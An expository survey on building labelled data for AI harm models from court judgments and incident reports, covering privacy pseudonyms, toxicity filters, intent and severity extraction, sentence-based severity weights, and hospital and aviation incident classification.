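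Jeong and Lee conclude that the model had learned artificial signs of innocence that real judgments do not contain. That is plausible, and cases invented from statutes carry the same danger. But the model had trained on Chinese cases, so the change of country and legal system may explain part of the failure. It also classified half of the convicted Korean defendants as innocent, which means it was more likely to predict "guilty" when the court had acquitted than when the court had convicted. This suggests that its predictions on these texts were unreliable in general, not simply too severe.

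### Names and offensive language

Court practice on names varies a lot between countries. The Malacky judgment gives initials for the two men and blanks out their dates of birth but keeps the date, the hour, the street and the nearby shop and restaurant, so anyone who lived there at the time could probably identify them. German courts omit all identifying information, whereas American federal courts normally publish defendants' names and remove only details such as birth dates, addresses and account numbers.

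*Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) treats courts' decisions to replace names with initials as training data. Its dataset contains about 256 gigabytes of mostly American legal and administrative text from 35 sources. Whenever a court replaces a name with initials, it has weighed the public's interest in open justice against the harm that publication could do. A model that learns to predict these decisions could filter other text, such as the web pages that developers use to train language models. The label is a judgement about the harm a text might cause, so it is more relevant to a text filter than the name of a crime.

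In their main privacy experiment, the team used published decisions of the US Board of Immigration Appeals, some of which give the applicant's full name and others only initials. They hid the words that referred to the applicant and trained a small language model to predict from a single paragraph which form the Board had used. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 80%.

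The team then took short biographies from an unrelated dataset and added one sentence to each. A sentence about seeking asylum or having survived torture made the model more likely to recommend initials, while a sentence about a criminal offence had less of this effect. This agrees with federal rules, which restrict disclosure in asylum and torture cases and allow it when there are criminal proceedings. The model had therefore learned at least part of the rule from examples. However, the terms most closely associated with initials also included a lot of general legal language with no evident connection to privacy. The team takes this as a sign that the model relied partly on irrelevant differences between the decisions.

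Another experiment used about 500 paragraphs in which American courts had called a party "Jane Doe" or "Jane Roe". The researchers compared the probabilities a model assigned to "Jane Doe" and to a random name in the same place. The gap in favour of the pseudonym was about three points larger for a model trained on the Pile of Law than for a standard model. The Pile of Law model assigned slightly too much probability to "Jane Doe" in general, but its advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

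Judges and lawyers may not use racist insults themselves, but a judge may quote one when it is evidence in a discrimination case. Automatic filters have difficulty making this distinction. Henderson and colleagues ran four toxicity filters on sentences from US Supreme Court opinions. One sentence came from *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), in which the Court described a state's ban on interracial marriage in order to strike it down. Another came from *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), in which the Court held that a free Black man whose ancestors had been slaves was not a citizen. All four filters scored the *Loving* sentence higher, at 0.52 to 0.94, compared with 0.26 to 0.54 for the *Dred Scott* sentence. A developer who removed high-scoring documents could therefore delete the civil rights decision and keep the racist one.

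The filters' scores also depended heavily on the length of the text. The team took 5,000 sentences that one filter had marked as toxic and added the two sentences before and after each. The average toxicity score fell by 55 to 57 percentage points. Some of these drops may be correct, since context can show that a sentence is a quotation, but the team also found clearly offensive passages among those whose scores fell.

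These experiments show that a model can learn something about privacy from court practice. For toxicity, they show only that existing filters differ from court practice, because nobody trained a new filter on the court texts. Court standards may be too lenient for some purposes. A model that reads text in short pieces may see a quoted insult without the sentence that condemns it, and Henderson and colleagues suggest that developers may need a stricter rule in that case.

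### Labels for fiduciary duty

American opinions are harder to split into parts than Slovak or Chinese ones because they have no standard passage of facts followed by a standard verdict. For *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, Nay (2023) therefore had a language model rewrite the opinions. A fiduciary is someone who must act in another person's interest, such as a trustee or an investment adviser. Nay chose fiduciary duty because an AI system that manages someone's money or affairs would be in a similar position.

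He began with more than 18,000 opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty, and kept the 1,000 that discussed it most. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 then converted each opinion into a series of steps. Each step has a state (the circumstances), an action and a "legal reward", which records whether the court viewed the action as positive, negative or unclear. The model then reviewed its output and discarded weak cases. Just over 500 opinions remained, with a median of seven steps.

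Nay then gave three models the state and action and asked for the reward. OpenAI's curie, from 2020, was right in 27% of cases, text-davinci-002 in 73% and text-davinci-003 in 78%. The test included only positive and negative steps, in roughly equal numbers, so a model that always gave one of those answers would score about 50%. Models could also answer "unsure", which was never correct and could explain curie's lower score. All three models are long obsolete, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

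The labels are less reliable than their origin in court opinions suggests. The model that scored highest had also written the labels, and paralegals were still reviewing them when Nay published the results. His printed example concerns M&T Bank, whose employees' pension plan offered the bank's own expensive funds. One step says that the bank "failed to monitor the Plan's investments" and assigns a negative reward, which the word "failed" already gives away.

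The label's meaning also depends on the stage of the proceedings. Several steps in the example begin with what the plaintiffs allege, and one refers to a "putative" class, meaning the court had not yet approved the group lawsuit. At an early stage, an American court generally assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a breach. If that is what happened here, "negative in the eyes of the court" means that the bank would have broken its duty if the allegations were true, not that the court found it had done anything wrong. The label is still useful for a harm model, which has to judge conduct as described.

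Nay's longer-term proposal was to use such steps as rewards, so that an AI system would learn from courts which actions are acceptable. *Context Reasoner* later did something similar with court cases on health privacy, but it rewarded the model for predicting the right label, not for behaving well in a task of its own.

### Facts written to fit the verdict

The most serious weakness of court data is that the court writes the fact description after reaching a decision and has to include whatever that decision requires. According to Bendová and colleagues' prompt, a Slovak fact description must contain every legal element of the offence, including intent or negligence. In one of their examples, a mother whose two children missed 93 and 194 hours of school is said to have "through negligence, exposed persons younger than eighteen years to the danger of neglect". A witness would not use this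 wording, which comes from the law she was convicted under.

The Malacky judgment does the same thing more subtly. Its description of the facts ends with the remark that the blow was aimed at a part of the body that is important for life. The court convicted the attacker of attempting a more serious injury than the one he caused, so it needed a reason to think he intended the more serious one, and it put that reason among the facts. A model trained on such texts may learn to recognise the court's conclusion rather than the evidence for it.

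This problem can be overstated, because a harm model does not have to forecast trials and can reasonably learn that certain established facts amount to a certain offence. The difficulty comes when the model has to judge a user's request or the log of an AI agent's actions, where nobody has established the facts and no lawyer has added phrases such as "through negligence".

Forecasting research gives some idea of how much the court's version of a case helps prediction. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) cites a review of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12, or 7%, actually did, and they were much less accurate than the others. The comparison is rough because the papers covered different courts and kinds of case.

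For *Legal Fact Prediction*, Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024) collected 657 Chinese civil cases, including disputes over rent, inheritance and personal injury. They asked language models whether the court had upheld each of the plaintiff's claims fully, partly or not at all. The models judged the same cases in two versions, one giving the facts as the court had found them and the other listing the evidence that each side had submitted. Performance was measured as the percentage of claims judged correctly.

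| Model | Evidence | Court's facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.67 | 55.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.80 | 56.44 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.09 | 49.45 |
| Llama3.1-Chinese-8B | 40.31 | 40.18 |

The three stronger models' accuracy fell by four to six points when they had to work from the evidence. Llama3.1-Chinese-8B's accuracy didn't fall, and neither did that of two specialised legal models on average. But those two had little accuracy to lose, since they scored only about 33%, and answering "fully upheld" every time would have scored 39%.

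Without the court's facts, GPT-4o's score fell by 11 points in cases where the defendant had submitted no evidence, but by only one point where both sides had submitted evidence. In those contested cases, it scored only 52% even with the court's facts. The court's facts therefore seem to help most in simple disputes.

The true loss is probably larger than these figures. Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4o to extract the lists of evidence from the judgments, so the "evidence" is a court's tidy account of what each side submitted, while real files are longer and messier. The cases are also civil, and an experiment with police reports or indictments would be more useful for a harm model, but published comparisons of that kind are hard to find.

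Models score much higher on criminal cases when they receive the court's text. In *ChJGBench*, Hu, Kong and colleagues gave nine models the court's findings of fact and the opening parts of the judgment, and eight of them scored between 0.96 and 0.98 out of 1 for naming the charge. In China these opening parts normally state the prosecution's charge, and courts seldom depart from it, so the models may have copied the answer. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the models could name the offence from a bystander's account.

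Acquittals are a special problem because their fact passage may give an account that the court did not believe. Jeong and Lee argue that the facts in criminal judgments generally follow the prosecution's story, even when the verdict is "not guilty". A training example could then describe a stabbing but carry the label "innocent" because the court doubted that the defendant was there. A harm model trained on such examples could learn that stabbing is harmless.

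Jeong and Lee tried to counter the prosecution's slant without further training by having one language model play both the judge and a defence lawyer. The judge gives a provisional answer, the lawyer looks for reasonable doubt, and the judge decides again. There are up to three rounds, on whether the act meets the definition of the offence, whether something such as self-defence justified it, and whether the defendant was responsible for his actions. The table gives the error rates on the Korean judgments in per cent, without the lawyer before the arrow and with the lawyer after it.

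| Model | Acquitted defendants called guilty | Convicted defendants called innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.49 → 16.69 | 9.99 → 31.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.19 → 29.89 | 1.16 → 36.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.73 → 46.39 | 45.08 → 19.05 |

With random guessing, the two error rates would add up to 100%. Without the lawyer, they added up to between 82% and 94%, so the models could barely tell acquittals from convictions. With the lawyer, the sums fell to between 48% and 66%. The judgments therefore contain signs of innocence, and the models use them better when prompted to look for them. But the lawyer did not affect severity consistently. It made Llama more likely to call acquitted defendants guilty, and it hardly changed the rate for GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model, from 59.71% to 58.46%.

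A dataset builder can also use documents written before the decision. *ClassActionPrediction* (2022) uses the complaints with which plaintiffs open American class actions, and *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) uses the documents that the parties and the court file while a case is pending. The verdict cannot have shaped these texts, but they have their own slant, because a plaintiff's lawyer writes a complaint to make the defendant's conduct look unlawful. A builder who paired the complaint with the court's account of the facts in the same case could at least measure how much the two differ, and train a model on both.

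## Extracting intent, outcome and severity from judgments

A verdict labels a whole case, but training a harm model often requires separate labels for what the actor intended, what happened to the victim and how serious it was. A developer may want the model to tell an attack from an accident that causes the same wound, or to rank a broken arm as more serious than a stolen bicycle. Injuries and losses are fairly easy to extract because courts describe them in set terms, but intent is much harder.

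### Why intent is hard to find

Courts have to infer intent from what the defendant did and said, and many fact descriptions contain only those actions. Jeong and Lee write that the mental state is "rarely stated explicitly" in real criminal cases, and illustrate this with a Korean case from November 2019. A 76-year-old man who had lost money at cards went home, came back with a knife and stabbed at the defendant, who suffered shallow cuts. After someone took the knife away, the defendant knocked the man to the floor, pressed a knee on his neck and called the police at 2:26 a.m. The defendant called again at 2:32 to ask why nobody had come. He kept up the pressure for about ten minutes, until officers arrived at 2:37, and the man died in hospital of asphyxiation.

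The description leaves out what the defendant wanted. Jeong and Lee use a language model to sort such a text into four slots: the actor, the victim or target, the act with its consequences, and the mental state. In their worked example, the mental state slot contains the two phone calls, which they read as a sign that he meant to hold the attacker until help came. That is a sensible reading of his purpose, but the calls are weaker evidence about knowledge or recklessness, since a man who calls the police may still realise that ten minutes of pressure on an old man's neck could kill him.

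The paper's instructions to the model are also inconsistent about mental state. The paper defines the mental state slot as something to infer from the context, but under the printed prompt the model must not infer missing information and must leave a slot empty if the facts do not fill it. A model that followed the prompt strictly would probably leave the slot blank in the cases where inference matters most.

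Slovak judgments have the opposite problem, because their facts already include the court's finding of intent or negligence. Dataset builders therefore tend to find either no statement of intent or one that reveals the court's conclusion. Judgments also lack the separate field for intent that some incident databases have.

Dataset builders can usually label intent in a conviction from the name of the offence, without reading the facts. Chinese criminal law recognises two mental states, intent and negligence, as An, Huang and colleagues explain in *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?* (2022), and the charge usually shows which one applies. Robbery is intentional, for example, and negligent homicide is negligent by definition. However, the label has only two values, and it doesn't work for acquittals, where the court may have found no intent or merely doubted the evidence. A model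 trained on it must still learn which facts indicate intent.

### Attributes, questions and keywords

Researchers first tried to supply the missing features by hand. In 2018, Zikun Hu and colleagues defined ten yes/no attributes, including intentional crime, death and physical injury, and trained a model to predict them along with the charge. They intended the attributes to help with rare charges, which have few training examples. Zhong, Xiao and colleagues object in *How Does NLP Benefit Legal System* (2020) that labeling the attributes manually takes a lot of time and makes the method hard to transfer to other datasets.

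The attributes helped with rare charges. When An and colleagues later compared several models on Chinese cases, Hu's model was about as accurate as two models of similar age (82.9% against 82.4% and 82.7%). But its average F1 score, which gives every charge equal weight, was 71.7%, against about 60% for the other two. BERT, a general language model from Google, reached 81.9% without any attributes, so better language models have reduced the need for them in charge prediction. A harm model may still need attributes, because its developer wants to know about intent and injury regardless of the charge.

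Other projects have a model answer questions about each case. In an example that Zhong and colleagues reprint, Bob borrows 2,000 yuan from Alice under a false pretext and pays it back after his arrest. The questions are whether Bob sold something (no), made up a fact (yes) and illegally took possession of someone else's property (yes). The answers lead to a verdict of fraud.

The last of these questions contains an unstated judgement about intent. Whether a borrower who lied committed fraud usually depends on whether he meant to repay when he took the money, and the short description does not include this. A person who answers "yes" to illegal possession has already made the legal judgement that the feature was supposed to support. The distinction comes up often. Jeong and Lee found 298 of their 2,121 Korean acquittals by searching for phrases about unpaid debts, many of them in fraud cases.

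Zhong and colleagues tested several models on questions of this type for divorce, labour and loan disputes. The best F1 scores were between 81 and 85 with all answers pooled, but between 59 and 73 when each element counted equally. The models were therefore much worse at finding the rarer elements. The cases were civil and the models are old, but in a criminal case a rare element could be the one that excuses the act.

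In *From Graph to Word Bag* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), legal experts drew a graph connecting theft, fraud, robbery and snatching with the elements that distinguish them. Snatching means grabbing property by force without attacking the owner. A program collected words typical of each crime and kept those close in meaning to its elements. During training, the model received an extra penalty if its attention to these words was too low. On 4,000 test cases, 1,000 for each crime, accuracy was 92.5%, compared with 88.8% for the same underlying language model without this method.

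This is a clear gain, but it concerns how people take property. All four crimes are intentional, so the test cannot show whether the model recognises intent. Some of the facts also contain the answer. In one example, the defendant "stole" a computer and the charge is theft.

A newer approach is to write out the elements of each crime and put them in a language model's prompt. For *JUREX-4E* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), legal experts spent seven months describing the elements of 155 Chinese charges, drawing first on statutes, then on court interpretations, leading cases and academic debate. Other experts rated these descriptions for six difficult crimes at 4.60 out of 5 on average, and a language model's descriptions at 3.96. The model's descriptions were reasonably precise but left out important conditions and typical cases.

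The better descriptions raised average accuracy on easily confused charges by only 0.65 points. For intent, this may be because the experts stated that a charge requires it but seldom explained how to recognise it in a witness's account. A description averages 472 words, of which 342 concern the conduct and its circumstances and only 42 the mental state. Liu and colleagues explain that the mental state is usually just intent or negligence. Splitting the law more finely doesn't remove the difficulty. In *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026), a model matches crime descriptions to 129 elements taken from legal articles, and it still has to judge from each crime description whether an element is present.

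### Tests of whether models use the elements

A model can predict charges accurately without checking the elements of the crime, for example by learning which words accompany which charge. An and colleagues designed three tests for this. Their models are obsolete, but a developer could run the same tests on a current harm model.

The team started from the four-element theory that most Chinese criminal judges apply. The elements are the subject (the person who can be liable), the object (the thing or interest that the law protects), the conduct (the harmful act) and the mental state. In the team's example of a case without the required mental state, a bus passenger picks up a wallet that another passenger dropped and gets off to return it, but cannot find the owner. He has taken someone else's property, but he is innocent because he never meant to keep it.

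CAIL2018 has hardly any innocent defendants, so the team turned to decisions by Chinese prosecutors not to bring a case. Prosecutors drop many cases for reasons other than innocence, such as the suspect's death, so two law graduates reviewed each decision and found 462 in which the suspect was truly innocent. The team added these to the data and used half of them for training.

Two law students then annotated 685 cases on seven charges that lawyers find hard to tell apart: robbery, forcible seizure, corruption, negligent homicide, causing a traffic accident and two kinds of misuse of funds. They labeled each sentence with the elements it concerned, if any. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.64, which is usable but shows that even people with legal training often disagree about where an element appears. They marked 1,161 sentences as relevant to the mental state, an average of 1.7 per case.

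A charge prediction model turns each sentence into a list of numbers. One test used a probe, a simple classifier trained to recover the elements from those numbers alone. The probe reached F1 scores of 51% to 85%, depending on the model and charge, compared with 19% to 27% for random labels, so the models had encoded much of the information. But language models with no training on charges did at least as well in most comparisons, and BERT did better before that training than after it. Ordinary knowledge of language is apparently enough to connect "car crash" with conduct. A probe also cannot show that a model uses the information to predict charges.

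Another test changed one fact so that the case met the definition of a different crime. The team took 200 cases of forcible seizure and added that the defendant was "armed with a baton" or "armed with a knife". Either weapon should turn the crime into robbery. For the last test, they deleted every sentence about one element from the annotated cases, which makes "innocent" the correct answer under the theory. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model kept its original charge, so lower numbers are better.

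| Model | Baton added | Knife added | Mental state deleted | Conduct deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 82.5 | 83.0 | 77.7 | 57.2 |
| TopJudge | 73.5 | 45.5 | 66.6 | 57.4 |
| Hu's attribute model | 93.5 | 91.0 | 75.3 | 61.9 |
| BERT | 88.0 | 14.5 | 86.6 | 70.4 |
| Lawformer, trained on legal text | 84.0 | 48.0 | 88.0 | 71.2 |

BERT usually changed its answer when the weapon was a knife but rarely when it was a baton. An and colleagues conclude that it had memorised a common phrase rather than the rule about weapons, and the size of the gap makes this hard to dispute. Hu's model uses legal attributes, but its answer still stayed the same more than 90% of the time for both weapons. It has only ten attributes for over 200 charges, which is too coarse to capture such differences.

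The deletion results are less bad than they look. A robbery description without its sentences on the mental state may still say that the defendant beat a woman and took her necklace. People don't do that by accident, so a human reader would probably keep the charge too. The training data also contained only 231 innocent cases, so the models had few examples from which to learn to answer "innocent". Deleting a sentence raised the probability of that answer, but rarely by enough to change the result. The comparison between columns is more informative, because it shows that every model's output changed less when the mental state was deleted than when the conduct was.

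These results are a warning for a harm model that should separate accidents from attacks, though they do not measure that ability directly, because none of the changed facts concerned the mental state. Besides changing the weapons, the team added violence to thefts and moved fatal traffic accidents to roads closed to the public, which turns one offence involving negligence into another, negligent homicide. A direct test would hold the act and the injury constant and change only what the actor knew or wanted. For example, a driver could break a cyclist's leg because he fails to notice her, or because he recognises her from an earlier quarrel and steers towards her. The baton result suggests that such a test should also express intent in unusual ways, because a model could learn phrases such as "threatened to kill" and miss a less common sign.

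### Newer models and real acquittals

Training a language model on many judgments does not solve the problem and can make it worse. *Beyond Guilt* tested DISC-LawLLM, a Chinese legal model, on a mixture of real convictions and invented acquittals. The model named the right charge in 61.07% of the guilty cases and recognised none of the innocent ones. Qwen2-7B, a general model, scored 29.82% overall when asked only for the charge, and 50.71% when also asked whether the defendant had acted in self-defence or an emergency, and whether age, disability or mental illness excused him. Neither added question concerns intent, so the improvement does not show that the model had become better at recognising intent.

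Invented acquittals also tend to make intent too easy to identify. Jeong and Lee reprint one in which a man is described as choking his wife until she stops moving "for the purpose of preventing her from jumping" off the building. They set it beside a real acquittal in which two men quarrel during a car journey. The passenger, who is stronger, punches the driver, they grapple, and the passenger falls, hits his head and dies days later. In the description, the driver wants to restrain the passenger, but whether he meant to injure him is not stated, so the reader has to infer that from who attacked first and how the fall happened. A model trained on the invented kind may learn to rely on a stated good purpose, which any offender could claim.

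Jeong and Lee's four slots help somewhat with invented acquittals. Asked directly, Qwen2.5-7B called 29.64% of innocent defendants guilty and 70.36% of guilty ones innocent. These error rates add up to 100%, which is no better than guessing. With the slots, the rates were 56.07% and 21.79% respectively, which add up to 78%. The model convicted more innocent defendants, as Jeong and Lee emphasise, but it also began to distinguish them from guilty ones. When Jeong and Lee removed the slots from their full method with the defence lawyer, the combined error rose from 45% to 55%.

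On real acquittals, the closest thing to a score for intent is the result for defendants whom the court did not consider personally responsible. The team found 87 of these 226 cases by searching for "no intent". Across all 226, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of guilty verdicts was 72.57% without the lawyer and 12.83% with it. The rates for the other grounds of acquittal fell further, by about 69 points. The lawyer therefore seems to make the model more likely to acquit in general, with no sign that it is especially good at spotting missing intent.

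The lawyer version's errors in the other direction are worrying for a harm model. It acquitted 404 convicted defendants, including 104 in fraud and embezzlement cases and 171 in assault or injury cases. In the fraud cases, the model typically erred by accepting an unsupported claim that the defendant had not meant to cheat. In the assault cases, it gave too much weight to self-defence when both sides had been fighting. Adding a defence lawyer to reduce false alarms could therefore make it easier for a dishonest user to explain away a harmful act.

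Commercial models also did poorly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash called 76.75% of the acquitted Korean defendants guilty without the lawyer and 61.95% with it. Jeong and Lee also scored whether models found the correct ground for each decision. Even with the lawyer, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini scored only 0.33 and 0.34 out of 1. Both models date from 2025 and are far behind the strongest models of late 2026, which may do considerably better. But the fact descriptions follow the prosecution's account, and a stronger model cannot recover evidence they omit.

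*J&H* (2025) is a more targeted test of language models. It takes the facts of a case and adds material that should not change the charge, such as a remark that it was a fine day, or a schoolchild's opinion that the defendant committed some other crime. Other versions insert the elements of a similar crime or mention the defendant's past offences. In one printed example, the past offences changed the model's answer, although Chinese law does not allow them to determine what the defendant is guilty of now. A model extracting intent might similarly conclude that a man with two convictions for assault must have pushed someone deliberately.

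A bad outcome can also affect judgements of intent. Psychologists call one form of this the Knobe effect, after the philosopher Joshua Knobe. In his best-known scenario, a company chairman starts a profitable programme, knowing it will harm the environment and not caring. Most people say he harmed the environment intentionally. If the programme helps the environment instead, and he cares just as little, most say he did not help it intentionally.

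*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tested language models for this effect using 80 scenarios and a scale from 0 to 10. In an earlier experiment it uses for comparison, people gave bad side effects an average intentionality rating of 7.62 and good ones 4.47. Models that had only learned to predict text gave similar ratings to both. After fine-tuning, the gap was significantly larger in every model tested.

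Developers would normally use fine-tuned models or people to fill in an intent feature, and both may record more intent when the side effect is bad. The feature would then partly repeat the outcome. However, the actors in these scenarios know what will happen, so the experiment does not show that models mistake real accidents for attacks. It also does not test whether a death leads to higher ratings than a bruise. A developer could check for the bias by giving the annotator the description with and without its ending and comparing the two answers.

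### Injuries and losses

Outcomes are easier to extract because someone has usually measured them before the trial. In China, appraisal agencies assign each injury one of five official grades (one for slight injuries, two for minor and two for serious) and estimate losses in money. The court then repeats the results in its judgment. *On Constructing a Knowledge Base of Chinese Criminal Cases* (Wu, Liebman and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that extracts these details to show how courts treat whole classes of cases.

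The system first assigns each sentence to a type, such as the prosecution's argument, the defence's argument or the facts the court accepted. Otherwise, a search for "lenient punishment" would mix what the defendant asked for with what the court decided. It then divides the long sentences of Chinese judgments into short segments and identifies who did what to whom in each. For injuries, searching for the names of the five grades is enough. For losses, it uses named entity recognition, which finds items such as names and sums of money. From "The total value of stolen items is 25,920 yuan", it records damage of 25,920 yuan.

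Keyword matching takes little computation and is probably accurate for the injury grade, because the terms are fixed. It can still fail where several people were hurt, or where the defence disputed the appraisal and the judgment contains two grades. Sums of money are riskier to extract this way, since a judgment may contain the value of the stolen goods, the amount returned, compensation and a fine. The figures can also have the wrong unit. An example of the system's output printed in the paper lists an earlier fine of "100000万元" for a man who received one year in prison for fraud. 万 means ten thousand, so the fine would be a billion yuan, which is almost certainly a unit error. A harm model trained on such figures would learn the wrong scale for sums of money.

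Even a correct figure describes only part of the outcome. The official grades measure physical injury but not fear or lasting distress. A loss of 5,000 yuan may be trivial for a shop but disastrous for a pensioner. A builder can keep the grade and the sum as separate features, but comparing different kinds of harm, such as a minor injury and the loss of a month's wages, requires a common unit.

### Severity weights from sentences

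A severity weight is a number that says how serious one kind of harm is relative to others. Prison sentences are an obvious source because courts use days, months and years for almost every serious crime. Criminologists at Cambridge used this idea for the Cambridge Crime Harm Index, which is meant to show the police where crime does the most harm. For each offence, the index takes the starting point in the sentencing guidelines of England and Wales for an offender without previous convictions, and converts it into days. The total for a district is

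*H* = *n*₁*w*₁ + *n*₂*w*₂ + … + *n*ₖ*w*ₖ

where *n* is the number of crimes of each kind and *w* is the weight of that kind. The weight is 5,475 days for murder, 1,825 for rape and 365 for robbery. One murder therefore counts as much as three rapes or fifteen robberies. A district with one murder and ten robberies scores 5,475 + 3,650 = 9,125. Another with 25 robberies has the same score, and so does one with five rapes, although the numbers of crimes are 11, 25 and 5.

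Two national statistics offices measure crime severity using the sentences that courts actually impose. The Crime Severity Score of the UK's Office for National Statistics is based on average sentences, including fines and community orders. For Canada's Crime Severity Index, Statistics Canada calculates each offence's weight by multiplying the share of convicted offenders who go to prison by their average term. If 40% of offenders went to prison for an average of 300 days, the weight would be 120. Statistics Canada then divides the weighted total by the population and compares the result with a base year.

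A developer could use such weights in training by multiplying the penalty for each error by the weight of the offence. Suppose a harm model assigns a murder and a robbery each only a 10% probability of harm. The ordinary penalty is 2.30 for both. If robbery has a weight of 1 and murder a weight of 15, the penalties become 2.30 and 34.5, so training corrects the error on the murder much more strongly. But each weight applies to a whole class of offence, so a robbery in which someone is threatened for a phone gets the same weight as one that leaves the victim disabled, even when the judgment contains the injury grade that would distinguish them.

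Criminal sentences depend heavily on blame as well as harm. Murder brings a far longer sentence than negligent homicide, although the victim dies in both. Courts also punish people for harm they attempted but did not cause, as in the shovel attack in Malacky. If a harm model has intent as a feature and learns severity from sentences, it counts intent twice.

Events after the crime also change the sentence. Wu and colleagues compared 75,655 Chinese battery cases in which the victim or the family had forgiven the defendant with 60,627 in which they had not. Courts were more lenient after forgiveness, whatever the severity of the injury. Forgiveness may reflect compensation or a family relationship, but it does not change how severe the injury was. Under the criminal code, intentionally causing a severe injury is punishable by three to ten years in prison, yet many attackers received less than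 three years with probation. A weight based on actual sentences, unlike one based on the statute, would include this leniency.

Previous convictions have a similar effect. Courts tend to imprison persistent shoplifters and fine first-time ones, so the average sentence for shoplifting partly depends on how many of those convicted have a record. The Cambridge index avoids this by assuming a first offence, which is a good reason to prefer it for a harm model, but policy still influences it. Legislators may raise penalties for an offence because it has become common or because they want to deter it, and they may lower or abolish them for reasons unrelated to harm. When Canada legalised cannabis in 2018, possessing a small amount immediately stopped being a crime for adults, although the drug had the same effect on users' health as the day before. Public rankings of crimes do not depend on penalties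 in this way, but they have their own biases.

With enough judgments, a builder could partly separate the effect of injury on sentence length from the effects of other factors. They would compare sentences for different injury grades among defendants with the same offence, mental state and criminal record, who also match on whether they confessed and whether they were forgiven. The remaining difference in days would be a better estimate of how much weight courts give to the injury. It would still reflect one country's penal policy and depend on extracting the mental state correctly from the text.

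## Incident reports as labelled cases of harm

A prison sentence reflects blame as well as harm, so a dataset builder who wants only the harm has to separate the two. Airlines, hospitals, device makers and employers have filed incident reports for decades, which need less separating because most of the reporting systems leave out blame. Newer collections cover AI incidents, but they depend on press coverage.

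### Aviation, hospitals, devices and workplaces

A typical incident report has fixed fields and a free-text narrative. In hospital reports, the fields include the date, place, type of event and severity of harm (Chen, Islam and colleagues, *Machine Learning to Prioritize High-Severity Patient Safety Events for Institutional Investigation*, 2026). Aviation narratives describe the series of events that may have caused the incident (*Sequential Classification of Aviation Safety Occurrences with Natural Language Processing*, 2025). In training, the narrative serves as the description of the case and the fields serve as its labels.

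The quality of the labels depends on how well each incident was investigated. A pilot can send a short account to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the American aviation regulator, and nobody visits the scene. After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board sends specialists, who may take a year or more to determine a probable cause. Manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency publishes these reports in MAUDE, one of several open collections that *A pathway from fragmentation to interoperability through standards-based enterprise architecture* lists. American employers record a workplace injury on a form that covers what the worker was doing, what happened, what the injury was and which object or substance caused it.

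These systems avoid assigning blame because people who expect punishment keep quiet. NASA removes names from pilots' reports, and the regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that the pilot reported promptly. American law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. An employer does not admit fault by recording an injury, nor does a manufacturer by reporting a device failure.

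The protection probably makes the narratives franker, but it limits what a harm model can learn from them. The reports seldom contain a finding on mental state, and because the waiver covers only unintentional violations, a pilot has a reason to describe a violation as unintentional. The police handle deliberate harm, so a model trained only on such reports would have many examples of accidents such as syringe mix-ups but very few of deliberate acts such as poisoning.

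Even the cause recorded in an incident report may be only the reporter's opinion. *Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care* describes a coding scheme for hospital and community reports that defines "contributory factors" as what the reporter believed led to the event. The researchers also changed the severity rating when the narrative described harm to patients or families that the original rating had missed.

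### How well models classify the narratives

Chen and colleagues used 101,239 reports that staff in a large Canadian hospital group filed between January 2017 and March 2025. Staff rate the severity of an event when they report it, but their ratings vary with their job and their knowledge of the scale. Safety specialists therefore screen the reports and pass the worrying ones to a committee, which labels each one as high severity, low severity, near miss or no safety concern. The committee labelled 2,675 reports, 1,037 of them as high severity. It never saw the other 98,564, which the researchers counted as not severe.

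They then trained several models to rank the events by severity from their narratives. The best model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, placed 83% of the high-severity events in its top 200. Sorting by the reporters' own ratings placed only 41% there.

The meaning of these figures depends on which reports the models had to rank, which the abstract omits. A fifth of the data was used for testing, so the test set should include about 207 high-severity events. If the test set held only reports that the committee had seen, it contained about 535 reports, and 200 drawn at random would include 37% of the severe ones. The reporters' ratings would then be hardly better than chance. If the test set came from the full collection, the model found about 170 severe events among some 20,000 reports, which would be remarkable.

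In the full collection, the label "not severe" usually means that a specialist decided not to pass the report on. If specialists overlooked severe events, the model learns to overlook similar ones, and it is scored as wrong when it flags an event they missed in the test set. The hospital had also removed all patient identifiers, so the researchers could not keep reports about the same patient in the same set. One nurse's account of a fall could therefore be in the training set and another nurse's account of the same fall in the test set.

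Krifors, Beskow and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem with labels in *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model*. Their 75,000 incident reports came from the Swedish region of Västmanland, where more than 500 people had classified them without a common standard. When the researchers showed OpenAI's o4-mini examples with manual labels, it agreed with the manual classification only about half the time. Written rules raised agreement to about 75%. The final prompt also included rules of thumb from experienced pharmacists, and the researchers used a second prompt to criticise each answer.

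On 200 new reports, o4-mini agreed with two pharmacists in 192 cases (96%) about whether the report concerned a medication error. It agreed in 153 cases (76.5%) about the category, such as prescribing, dispensing or administration. The first figure may overstate the model's ability, because Krifors and colleagues describe the 200 as medication error reports but do not say how many the pharmacists confirmed. If the pharmacists confirmed nearly all of them, a model that always answered "yes" would have scored almost as well. The category is more useful to a harm model because it shows where in the process the error happened.

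They also had the model produce six answers for each report, and suggest that a person check any report on which the answers split 4–2 or 3–3. A dataset builder could use the same method to find doubtful labels cheaply, though it would miss any error the model makes every time.

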